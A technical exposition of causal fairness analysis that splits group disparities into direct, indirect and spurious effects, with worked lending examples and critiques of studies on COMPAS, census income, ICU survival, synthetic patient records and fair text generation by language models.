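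For the step in between, we hold $Z_1$ at its population rate of 50% and still update $Z_2$. Among people with $X=1$, the share with $Z_2=1$ is 0.21/0.31 = 68% if $Z_1=1$ and 0.10/0.19 = 53% if $Z_1=0$. The average of these is 60%, which gives 1 + 0.50 + 0.60 = 2.10. The first background factor therefore accounts for about 0.14 of the gap and the second for about 0.10. (The paper prints 0.06 and 0.18 because it uses 0.21/0.31 for both values of $Z_1$.)

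The first part consists of $Z_1$'s own contribution to the outcome, 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12, and another 0.02 that arises because $Z_1$ also affects $Z_2$.

Dividing a gap can also reveal confounders that offset each other. The lender that rewarded age and penalised flood risk had gaps of zero. If the groups are the same size, adjusting the first group's approval rate for age moves it from 50% to 46%, and adjusting for flood risk as well brings it back to 50%. The gap of zero therefore consists of +4 points from age and −4 from flood risk.

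### Why causal order matters

Starting with $Z_2$ would require holding $U_2$ at its population distribution while updating $U_1$. But $U_2$ determines how a person's $Z_2$ would respond to different values of $Z_1$, and we observe each person with only one value of $Z_1$.

Plečko and Bareinboim use two models to prove that the observed data don't determine how much of the gap would be assigned to $U_2$ if it were taken first. Both models have four types of people: those whose $Z_2$ copies $Z_1$, those whose $Z_2$ is the opposite of $Z_1$, those whose $Z_2$ is always 1, and those whose $Z_2$ is always 0. The shares of these types are 0%, 25%, 50% and 25% in the first model, and 25%, 50%, 25% and 0% in the second. In both models, $Z_2$ equals 1 for half of the people with $Z_1=1$ and three quarters of those with $Z_1=0$, and all the observed data are the same. But the average outcome at $x_0$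 with only $U_2$ held fixed is 1 in the first model and 0.93 in the second. The gap at $x_0$ is −0.25, so taking $U_2$ first would assign it half of the gap in the first model and less than a quarter in the second.

The software will still return an answer if an analyst puts $Z_2$ first in the adjustment formula. In the two-confounder example, swapping $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ leaves the table unchanged, so whichever comes first gets the larger part of the gap. Only the direction of the arrow between them justifies one order over the other. If there is no arrow, both orders are legitimate but may still divide the gap differently.

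Hidden causes shared by the attribute and the confounders create another difficulty. Plečko and Bareinboim extend the method to assign parts of the gap to these causes, and state conditions under which the data determine the parts. However, their formula doesn't reproduce their own example. A direct calculation from the example's model assigns 1/24 of a unit to one hidden cause and 1/8 to the other, but the formula assigns 1/12 to each. The formula doesn't seem to account for the link that observing $x$ creates between the hidden causes. For example, if group membership requires at least one of two causes, a member who lacks the first must have the second.

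### Sex and age in the COMPAS scores

The gap for White defendants in the COMPAS data was −0.026 (±0.004). The 2023 paper attributes −0.004 (±0.002) of it to sex and −0.022 (±0.004), about 85% of the total, to age. If all defendants were White but had the whole pool's mix of men and women, the tool would predict high risk 0.4 percentage points more often than it does for actual White defendants. Giving them the pool's mix of ages as well would add another 2.2 points.

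Neither sex nor age causes race, so their associations with race must come from hidden shared causes, and the formula is in doubt in that case. It is safest to read the two figures as the results of adjusting for sex first and then for age. The paper doesn't report the opposite order.

They also cover only one of the two gaps. Suppose White defendants were a third of the pool, and sex and age mattered equally to both groups. The gap for non-White defendants would then be +1.3 points and the spurious effect 3.9 points. To divide the full effect, Berarducci and colleagues calculate each step for both groups and take the difference.

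### Marital status and income by sex

Berarducci and colleagues applied this division to women's greater chance of a low income in US census data. Earlier we saw that their second analysis found almost no total effect. Its full results, in percentage points, are:

| Component | Points |
|---|---|
| Observed disparity | 17.36 |
| Total effect | 0.53 |
| Spurious effect | 16.83 |
| of which relationship | 16.85 |
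| of which native country | −0.02 |

The order puts relationship before native country, which is questionable because people's country of birth is fixed long before their role in a household. This probably makes little difference, since native country contributes so little. Treating relationship as a confounder is a bigger problem. If relationship is a mediator, native country is the only confounder left. If native country's contribution is still close to zero on its own, the spurious effect would almost vanish, and the total effect would be about 17 points instead of half a point.

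Overlap is also poor. The relationship variable has separate categories for husbands and wives, so the dataset has almost no women in the husband category from whom to estimate a low-income rate. Smoothing would fill in a rate close to 50%. The small total effect therefore depends partly on rates for a group that is almost absent from the data.

In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim classify these variables differently. They examine the 2018 earnings of US government employees, among whom men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. They treat age, race and nationality as confounders, and marital and family status as mediators, along with education and work-related variables. The direct effect is $9,980 (±$1,049), the indirect effect $5,126 (±$778), and the counterfactual spurious effect −$1,675 (±$955).

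These figures don't quite add up. Under the paper's own sign convention they total $16,781, but adding them directly gives $13,431, so it isn't clear which group the spurious part favours. Either way, the spurious part is only about an eighth of the size of the disparity, compared with 97% in the automated analysis. The two studies cover different years and populations and measure income differently, so how each one classifies family variables may not explain the whole contrast. But that classification is the most obvious reason why one analysis finds a large effect of gender and the other finds almost none.

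The mediator reading is more plausible for gender. Whether someone is a husband or a wife depends almost by definition on their sex, and women are more likely than men to become single parents.

Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis*, treat marital status, age and sex as confounders of the relationship between race and income in data from the 1994 census. White people were 10.4 percentage points more likely than others to earn over $50,000. The paper attributes 5.7 of these points to the spurious path, 3.2 to the indirect path and 1.5 to the direct path. If race affects people's chances of marrying, for instance through employment, some of the 5.7 points belong to the indirect effect.

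The second dataset contains 466,566 home loans from Washington State in 2016. The acceptance rate for Asian applicants differed from everyone else's by only 0.5 points. They found a direct effect of 3.0 points against Asian applicants, mostly offset by a spurious effect of 1.7 points and an indirect effect of 0.9 points in the applicants' favour. The confounders include the type of loan, which is also a mediator if lenders steer applicants of different races towards different loans.

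### Survival over time

An outcome such as death in hospital is fixed at one moment, but a disparity can grow, shrink or reverse over the following months. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, extends the decomposition to the time until an event. For each time $t$, let

$$\Phi(t) = P(T > t \mid X, Z, W)$$

be the probability that a patient with given characteristics survives beyond $t$. This probability depends only on the attribute, the confounders and the mediators, so it can take the place of $Y$ in the standard fairness model. Repeating the decomposition at each $t$ shows how the direct, indirect and spurious contributions develop.

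The new difficulty is censoring. For some patients, researchers know only that they were still alive when the study ended. Plečko's doubly robust estimator handles this with a further set of weights. If similar patients had a one in four chance of still being under observation at time $t$, a patient who is alive and under observation then counts four times. The estimator also corrects for errors in the survival model and uses cross-fitting.

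Plečko applied the method to 249,958 patients admitted to intensive care in 181 Australian hospitals between January 2023 and July 2024. Only 10,436 (4.2%) were Indigenous. Estimating how all patients would fare if they were Indigenous would require each Indigenous patient to stand for 24 people on average. The study avoids this by using the counterfactual spurious effect, which requires estimating how non-Indigenous patients would fare with the ages and other confounders of Indigenous patients. The data include plenty of non-Indigenous patients for this estimate.

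During the first three weeks after admission, non-Indigenous patients had an increasing survival advantage. It then shrank, and by day 180 the estimate slightly favoured Indigenous patients, although the confidence interval includes zero from about day 80 onwards. The components didn't fade in the same way:

- The indirect path, through chronic disease and severity of illness, lowered Indigenous patients' survival by almost 3 percentage points by day 50, and by more after that.
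- The spurious path raised their survival by a growing amount up to day 180, probably because they were younger on admission.
- The direct path also raised their survival, and its contribution levelled off after about 50 days.

These contributions are large for a group in which fewer than 10% of patients died. The difference in survival at six months, taken alone, suggests that the two groups fared about equally well and hides the growing harm from Indigenous patients' poorer health on arrival.

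The second outcome, readmission to intensive care, is harder to study because patients who die can't return. Death and readmission also share unrecorded causes, such as frailty, so the patients who die are not a random sample of those who might have been readmitted. Plečko assumes a particular form of dependence between time to death and time to readmission, and repeats the analysis with weak, medium and strong dependence. Indigenous patients had a greater burden of readmission, and the difference grew over time. The indirect path increased the difference and the spurious path reduced it, again probably because of age. The direct path also seemed to increase it, but the intervals were too wide to determine the size of the effect.

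Plečko names remoteness as a possible hidden confounder. Living far from a hospital could be associated with being Indigenous, and could also affect how ill people are on arrival and how they fare after discharge. The analysis includes a postcode-based measure of socioeconomic status, but this may not capture distance to a hospital. If remoteness is a confounder, some of what the study reports as direct or indirect effects is spurious.

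## Building models with no spurious effect

Suppose the lender with two neighbourhoods replaces its loan officers with a model trained on their past decisions, and leaves the group column out of the training data. The officers approved 78% of applicants from good neighbourhoods and 23% of the rest, so the model learns to approve at those rates. It approves 67% of the first group and 39.5% of the second. The overall approval rate would be 56% if everyone's group were set to either value, so the total effect is zero and the entire 27.5-point disparity is spurious, compared with a spurious effect of 25 points under the officers.

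Dropping the attribute therefore makes the spurious effect slightly larger. The officers gave a good neighbourhood 50 points, and the model gives it 55. The extra 5 come from the officers' preference for the first group, whose members mostly live in good neighbourhoods. Bayer and colleagues describe this as a general problem with training on biased decisions. Clustering avoids it because it sorts people into groups without learning from past decisions. But even in clustering, dropping the attribute removes only the direct effect.

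A spurious effect occurs only when groups differ in their confounders and the model's output depends on those confounders. A developer can try to remove the effect by changing the confounders, the training or the finished outputs.

### Transforming the confounders

Bayer and colleagues change the data before fitting a model:

1. They map the first group's confounders onto the second group's distribution, changing values as little as possible. This technique is called optimal transport.
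2. They do the same for the mediators, among people whose confounders now match.
3. They leave the attribute out of the model's inputs.

The first step targets the spurious effect, the second the indirect effect, and the third the direct effect. The user can choose which steps to apply.

For the lender, the first step has to reduce the share of the first group living in good neighbourhoods from 80% to 30%, so it relabels a random five eighths of the members who live there as living elsewhere. The original rule, $0.2 + 0.1X + 0.5Z$, then approves 45% of the first group and 35% of the second. In the transformed data, the spurious effect is zero and the total effect is still 10 points.

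The spurious effect is zero only if we accept the relabelled neighbourhoods as the confounder. An auditor using the real addresses would calculate a spurious effect of about 19 points and a total effect of about −9. In a good neighbourhood, the lender now approves about 49% of first-group applicants and 70% of second-group applicants, because it relabels only the first group. The transformation uses group membership, so it adds an effect of group that offsets much of the spurious disparity.

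The transformation also has to respect causal order. In an example by Plečko and Bareinboim, a company hires half of all applicants regardless of their test score. It also hires the remaining men with high scores and the remaining women with low scores. Men and women have the same scores and the same 75% hiring rate. The company then transports women's scores and outcomes together onto men's. This makes gender independent of everything else in the data, but it creates an indirect effect of −12.5 points. The joint transport lowers the scores of women who were not hired, so the hiring outcome changes the test score, which is one of its causes.

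### Penalising the effect in training

The developer can instead leave the data alone and add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{average squared error} + \lambda \cdot SE^2.$$

In each round of training, the developer runs the current model on the data, estimates both gaps, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the sum. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on removing the spurious effect.

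For the lender, take a linear model that uses both group and neighbourhood. Its spurious effect is half its neighbourhood weight, because the groups' shares in good neighbourhoods differ by 50 points. Minimising the sum gives:

| $\lambda$ | Weight on group | Weight on neighbourhood | Total effect | Spurious effect | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| 0.72 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 35 |
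| Very large | 0.35 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 |

The penalty reduces the spurious effect but leaves the disparity unchanged. As the model relies less on neighbourhood, it uses group membership instead, and the spurious effect becomes a direct effect. To prevent this, the developer must also constrain the total effect or drop group membership from the inputs. With group membership dropped and a very large $\lambda$, this model would give everyone the same 56%.

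Schröder and colleagues penalised worst-case bounds on all three effects during training, which reduced the model's accuracy almost to the level of guessing.

### Correcting the outputs

Subtracting each group's gap from its members' scores does not remove the spurious effect. If the lender took 10 points from everyone in the first group and gave 15 to everyone in the second, the average scores would become 60% and 50%, which are the interventional rates of the original rule. But neighbourhood would still count for 50 points, so the spurious effect would still be 25. The correction would add an opposing direct effect, making the total effect −15.

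The correction has to change how the output depends on neighbourhood. For each applicant, the lender can remove the neighbourhood term $0.5Z$ and put its population average in its place. Since 60% of applicants live in good neighbourhoods, the average is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the rule becomes

$$0.2 + 0.1X + 0.3 = 0.5 + 0.1X.$$

The approval rates are 0.60 and 0.50 whether we observe the group or set it, so the spurious effect is zero and the total effect stays at 0.10. This result also holds in an audit with real addresses. A rule that used income would need a further correction, because neighbourhood can also affect approval through income.

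The corrected rule discards the information in the address. Suppose the original formula gave each applicant's true chance of repaying. The corrected rule gives 50% to second-group applicants from good neighbourhoods, 70% of whom repay, and 60% to first-group applicants from elsewhere, 30% of whom repay. It therefore ranks these two sets of applicants in the wrong order.

The average squared error is 0.246 for a uniform rule that gives everyone 56%, 0.172 for the original formula and 0.232 for the corrected one. The correction therefore loses about four fifths of the original formula's improvement over the uniform rule. In a city where neighbourhood is only a weak predictor of repayment, both this loss and the spurious effect would be much smaller.

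### The Fair Prediction Theorem

The Fair Prediction Theorem, which Plečko and Bareinboim prove in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, shows why aiming for an observed disparity of zero is a poor way to remove a spurious effect. Many standard methods use this target, which is easy to check and needs no causal diagram.

The theorem concerns linear models that fit the standard fairness model, with every coefficient drawn at random between −1 and 1. For each model, the developer picks the most accurate linear predictor with a disparity of zero. Under the theorem, the probability that this predictor's direct, indirect and spurious effects are all zero is zero.

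The lender shows how this happens. A linear predictor with weight $b$ on group and $c$ on neighbourhood has a disparity of $b + 0.5c$. The developer needs this to be zero and otherwise wants as much accuracy as possible. Neighbourhood is informative, so the best choice keeps its full weight, $c = 0.5$, and sets $b = -0.25$:

| | Good neighbourhood | Other neighbourhood | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
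| $x_1$ | 66% | 16% | 56% |
| $x_0$ | 91% | 41% | 56% |

The spurious effect is still 25 points, but a direct effect of −25 points cancels it in the observed disparity. This predictor's squared error is 0.201. Setting both effects to zero would require predicting 56% for everyone, which raises the error to 0.246, so an optimiser constrained only on the disparity gains nothing by doing so.

A probability of zero rules out only effects of exactly zero, so the effects could still be very small. The theorem also guarantees that, for some tolerance $\epsilon$, at most a quarter of the random models have all three effects within $\epsilon$ of zero. But such a tolerance must exist whenever exact zeros have probability zero, and the theorem doesn't give its size. Experiments are needed to measure how large the remaining effects are in practice.

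Plečko and Bareinboim ran one on the COMPAS data. They trained a random forest without any fairness constraint and compared it with three methods that aim for zero disparity:

- Reweighing changes how much each training record counts, so that race and reoffending are unrelated in the weighted data.
- The reductions approach builds the constraint into the training of a logistic regression.
- Reject-option classification trains an ordinary random forest and then gives each racial group its own cut-off.

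All three methods greatly reduced the observed disparity, but none reliably brought the direct, indirect and spurious effects to zero. The comparison used only one dataset, though it included a method from each stage of model building.

Causal statistical parity is the stricter target of setting all three effects to zero. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a continuous attribute, such as age, has infinitely many pairs of values to compare, and that a condition met for one pair may not hold for the others.

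### Confounders that may stay

A developer may not need to remove the whole spurious effect. If a court accepts the use of age as a business necessity, for example, the model may keep the part that comes from age. Earlier work on fairness along causal paths did not specify how large a permitted effect should be. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) proposes that a barred effect must be zero and a permitted effect must be as large in the prediction as it is in the real outcome.

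The second half of the rule stops a developer from using a permitted confounder to justify more disparity than it actually accounts for. Suppose age accounts for 4 points of the group difference in actual repayment and neighbourhood for 15, and a court accepts only age. The model's spurious effect must then be 4 points, all from age. If the developer deletes neighbourhood and retrains, and older people tend to live in better areas, the model may give age too much weight. The part that comes from age would then exceed 4 points, for the same reason that the lender's neighbourhood weight rose from 50 to 55.

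Treating age and neighbourhood differently requires a more detailed diagram than the standard fairness model, and the number of paths to check can grow quickly.

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the rule to COMPAS, in a scenario where a court permits age and sex but bars the direct and indirect effects of race. They compare COMPAS's predictions with a replacement that removes the barred effects by optimal transport. The table gives each path's contribution, in percentage points, to the difference between non-White and White defendants:

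| Path | Actual reoffending | COMPAS | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (barred) | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Indirect (barred) | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Spurious (permitted) | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

COMPAS fails on both barred effects. Its spurious effect passes because it doesn't differ significantly from the one in actual reoffending (p = 0.30), and the replacement's passes for the same reason (p = 0.32). Both passes are weak evidence, because with margins of error of 1.2 to 1.6 points, the test could easily miss a model in which the effect of age and sex was a third too large.

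They also compared four choices of which variables to permit. Permitting neither confounders nor mediators gave the smallest disparity, but the scores were less accurate and had the least consistent meaning across groups. Permitting both had the opposite result. The corrected lender's scores also differ in meaning between groups, since a score of 60% corresponds to a repayment rate of 70% in one group and a score of 50% corresponds to 35% in the other. Permitting only the confounders made little difference on COMPAS, where the spurious effect is already small.

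### From a score to a decision

So far the model's output has been a probability, but an applicant gets either a loan or a refusal. If the corrected lender approves everyone with a score above 55%, it approves the whole first group and nobody in the second, so the total effect rises from 10 points to 100. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a starker example, in which a company used to hire 51% of men and 49% of women. An accurate model scores every man at 0.51 and every woman at 0.49, so a cut-off of 0.5 increases the disparity from 2 points to 100.

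The lender's spurious effect stays at zero here because its rule ignores neighbourhood. If a model's spurious effect is zero only through cancellation, applying a cut-off can make it nonzero. The earlier lender that scores young applicants at 30%, middle-aged ones at 50% and old ones at 70% has a spurious effect of zero because the first group has more of both the young and the old. With a cut-off of 60%, it approves only the old, who make up 40% of the first group and 20% of the second, so the spurious effect is 20 points. With a cut-off of 40%, it refuses only the young, who make up the same shares, so the spurious effect is −20 points.

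To separate what the cut-off adds, Plecko and Bareinboim define the margin complement. For a score $S$ and cut-off $t$, it is

$$M = \mathbb{1}(S \ge t) - S,$$

where the first term is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. An old applicant with a score of 0.7 has a margin complement of +0.3 at a cut-off of 0.6. The decision is the sum of $S$ and $M$, so its spurious effect is the spurious effect of the score plus that of the margin complement, and the same holds for the direct and indirect effects. In the age example, the score contributes zero and the margin complement contributes all 20 points. They also prove that, under the standard fairness model, the most accurate score has the same three effects as the real outcome. Whatever else appears in the decisions must then come from the cut-off.

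This adds a choice between weak and strong versions of the business-necessity rule. Under weak business necessity, the score may carry a permitted effect at its real size, but the cut-off must not add to it. Strong business necessity lets the cut-off add any amount, so a spurious difference of 2 points in the outcome could become one of 100 points in the decisions.

In the COMPAS data, rounding the scores at a cut-off of 50% significantly increased the spurious difference between the groups. The scores alone would have met the requirement, because their spurious effect was close to that in actual reoffending. A developer who checks only the scores would miss the increase, so it makes sense to calculate the effect from the final decisions too. Another remedy is a lottery that approves each applicant with a probability equal to their score. Its approval rates match the average scores, but it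 will sometimes refuse a person with a high score and approve one with a low score.

### Fair clustering

Bayer and colleagues built an early system around the spurious effect as defined by observed and interventional disparity. In their example, an advertiser clusters internet users into audiences for job adverts. Fairness methods usually require each group to be equally represented in every audience. Suppose people of different races have the same browsing habits but tend to live in different countries, and country influences the clustering. Balancing the audiences then forces the algorithm to use race directly to offset the spurious effect of country.

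The three-step transformation was tested on 1994 US census records and on COMPAS, with two clusters in each. Ordinary clustering had large direct, indirect and spurious effects. Dropping the protected attribute removed only the direct effect. Balanced clustering brought the disparity close to zero but left small direct and indirect effects. The full transformation made all three effects small, but skipping its first step left a large spurious effect.

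The spurious effect did fall, but they did not measure how well the new clusters group similar people together, so any loss in clustering quality is unknown. Their clusters are also made up of real people, so the disagreement over relabelled and real addresses could arise here too.

### Synthetic patient records

Hospitals and researchers sometimes share artificial records in place of real ones. Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani (2025), in *FairCauseSyn*, used a language model to generate such records from data on 299 heart-failure patients. The attribute is sex, the confounder is age, the mediators are clinical measurements and the outcome is death. The system puts representative records into a prompt, checks the generated ones against fairness and fidelity requirements, and revises the prompt until they pass. Nagesh and colleagues then trained an ordinary predictor and a causally fair one on both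 kinds of data. The spurious effects, in percentage points with standard deviations, were:

| | Real records | Synthetic records |
|---|---|---|
| In the data | 1.2 ± 5.6 | 0.6 ± 5.8 |
| Ordinary predictor | 0.9 ± 4.8 | 3.6 ± 5.5 |
| Causally fair predictor | 2.2 ± 6.4 | −1.0 ± 5.6 |

Every value is well within one standard deviation of zero, so there is no evidence that the spurious effect fell. If the spread comes from sampling, reducing it to half a point would take more than 100 times as many patients. Nagesh and colleagues acknowledge that spurious effects remain a problem for their method. Their headline result, a 70% reduction in bias, seems to refer to the direct effect, which is 0.7 points for the fair predictor on real data and 0.2 on synthetic data. They don't report how accurately either predictor forecasts death.

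### Stories from language models

The strongest results come from the system for causally fair text generation that Okanović and colleagues published in October 2026. A user might ask a language model for realistic stories about job applicants, including their sex, age, education and salary. The system handles such a request in five steps:

1. It extracts the variables from the request.
2. It fits a statistical model to survey data on the relevant population.
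3. It obtains a causal diagram, either from a library or from a language model.
4. It asks the user which effects to remove and transforms the population data accordingly.
5. It draws one person's attributes from the transformed data and tells the language model to write a story with exactly those attributes.

The language model only writes up a record that the system has already chosen, so the method works almost equally well with very different models and needs no access to their weights. To remove the spurious effect, the system transforms the confounders so that, for example, men and women in the stories have the same mix of ages. The objection about real addresses doesn't apply when the system invents the whole person, because a fictional applicant has no age other than the one the system assigns.

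Okanović and colleagues tested four open-weight models with three US surveys and one simulated population. They estimated the effects from attributes that one of the four, Qwen3.8-27B, read back from all the stories, including its own. For final outcomes, such as salary, the average size of the counterfactual spurious effect was 2.98 points in the reference populations and 0.08 in the stories. For intermediate outcomes, such as income in a study of drug use, it was 0.76 points in the reference populations and 0.09 in the stories. When they removed all three effects, the average disparity in final outcomes fell from 6.56 points to 0.54, and each component was at most 0.40, so the disparity was not small because large effects cancelled out.

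They also tried a business-necessity exception on the simulated population, which allowed effects of sex on salary that pass through education. The spurious effect still fell from 4.34 points to 0.05, but the disparity fell only from 9.27 to 4.15 because the allowed effects remained.

The stories no longer match the real population, which is intended but makes them unsuitable for learning what applicants are like. Okanović and colleagues don't measure any loss in writing quality. The method also needs good population data, and it keeps or removes all confounders together, so a user can't keep age while removing region.

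The system also can't remove an association that users build into their own requests, for example by supplying each applicant's sex and age and asking mostly for older men and younger women. Its guarantee then holds only among people of the same age. In the test of this setting, the spurious effect fell because Okanović and colleagues supplied ages they had already transformed.

The causal diagram matters as much in building a model as in auditing one. Okanović and colleagues tested how well language models could propose a diagram for twelve cases, with five attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the reference diagram in 85% of attempts, and the best open-weight model did so in 60%. One case asked how an author's language affects whether a platform removes a message. The reference diagram treats the message's content as something language affects, but GPT-6 Astra treated content as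 a confounder in three of five attempts. Okanović and colleagues consider both readings defensible. Removing only the spurious effect would remove the influence of content under GPT-6 Astra's confounder diagram but keep it under the reference diagram.
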